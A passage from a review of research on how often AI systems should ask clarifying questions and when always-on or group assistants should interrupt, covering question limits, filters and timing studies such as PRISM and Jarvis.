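| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the models kept 86% to 94% of their total score. The last column is more informative, because the models would have earned much of that total without asking anything. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on the user. A limit of three is worthwhile for a user who would give up about two points of the task score to save one unit of attention.

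Models differed much more in how much they gained from each question than in how many they asked. In simulated telephone support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and raised its score by 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and raised its score by 31.9. Across all four kinds of task, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention as any other model.

Telling the models to ask sparingly saved only 16% of the user's attention. Letting them ask only when the estimated information gain was high enough saved none, and the models gained less from each unit of attention. Zhang and colleagues call this second rule a "value-of-information" filter, but the filter doesn't estimate how the answer would improve the result, so its failure isn't evidence against REVOIR's method. Checking each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said saved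 a further 13% at the same limits.

Asking too little can be a bigger problem than asking too much. In the shopping tasks, users had about seven unstated requirements each, and models with no limit on questions found only 31% of them. The results also depend heavily on how much the simulated users reveal. When GPT-6 Astra was allowed one question, checking against the record raised its score by 11.7 points with users who revealed only what it asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points with users who followed the original tests' instructions.

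### When an assistant speaks first

An always-on assistant, such as one in smart glasses, has to decide when to speak without being asked. An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* surveys research on this decision and organizes it around a rule much like LookOut's, which is to intervene only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected downsides of interrupting. According to the survey, researchers between 1999 and 2017 worked out these downsides carefully but had no assistant that could help much. Those who have built capable assistants since 2024 hardly cite that work, and each group has rediscovered only some of the downsides, such as false alarms or mental effort.

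*PRISM*, by Fu, Tan and colleagues, describes one of these newer systems. The system estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely she is to accept it, and stays silent if nothing suggests a need. It begins the slower, more compute-intensive reasoning about what to do only when the estimates justify it. Estimating acceptance separately makes sense because a worker on the telephone may need help but not want it at that moment.

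One paper argues that the main obstacle is the lack of a tested measure of whether an interruption did any good. Mobile health researchers have such measures. They can randomly vary when an app prompts people and track the effect on an outcome they already know is meaningful. Nobody has an equivalent for an assistant that might comment on anything, so developers can't reliably train one to decide when to interrupt.

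Conversations between several people make the problem harder, because one remark interrupts everyone. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) notes that existing tests usually count only one moment as the correct time to speak and often use artificial conversations. Its own test keeps the assistant's remark the same but varies its timing, and compares the timings with what participants say they would prefer.

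The form of an interruption may matter as well as its timing. *Jarvis* (2026) tested a speech assistant for group discussions that at first spoke up when it detected a problem, and later raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. Ratings for not being intrusive rose from 3.57 to 4.70, while ratings of its timing hardly changed. But raising a hand always came second, so the improvement may be partly due to people getting used to the assistant.
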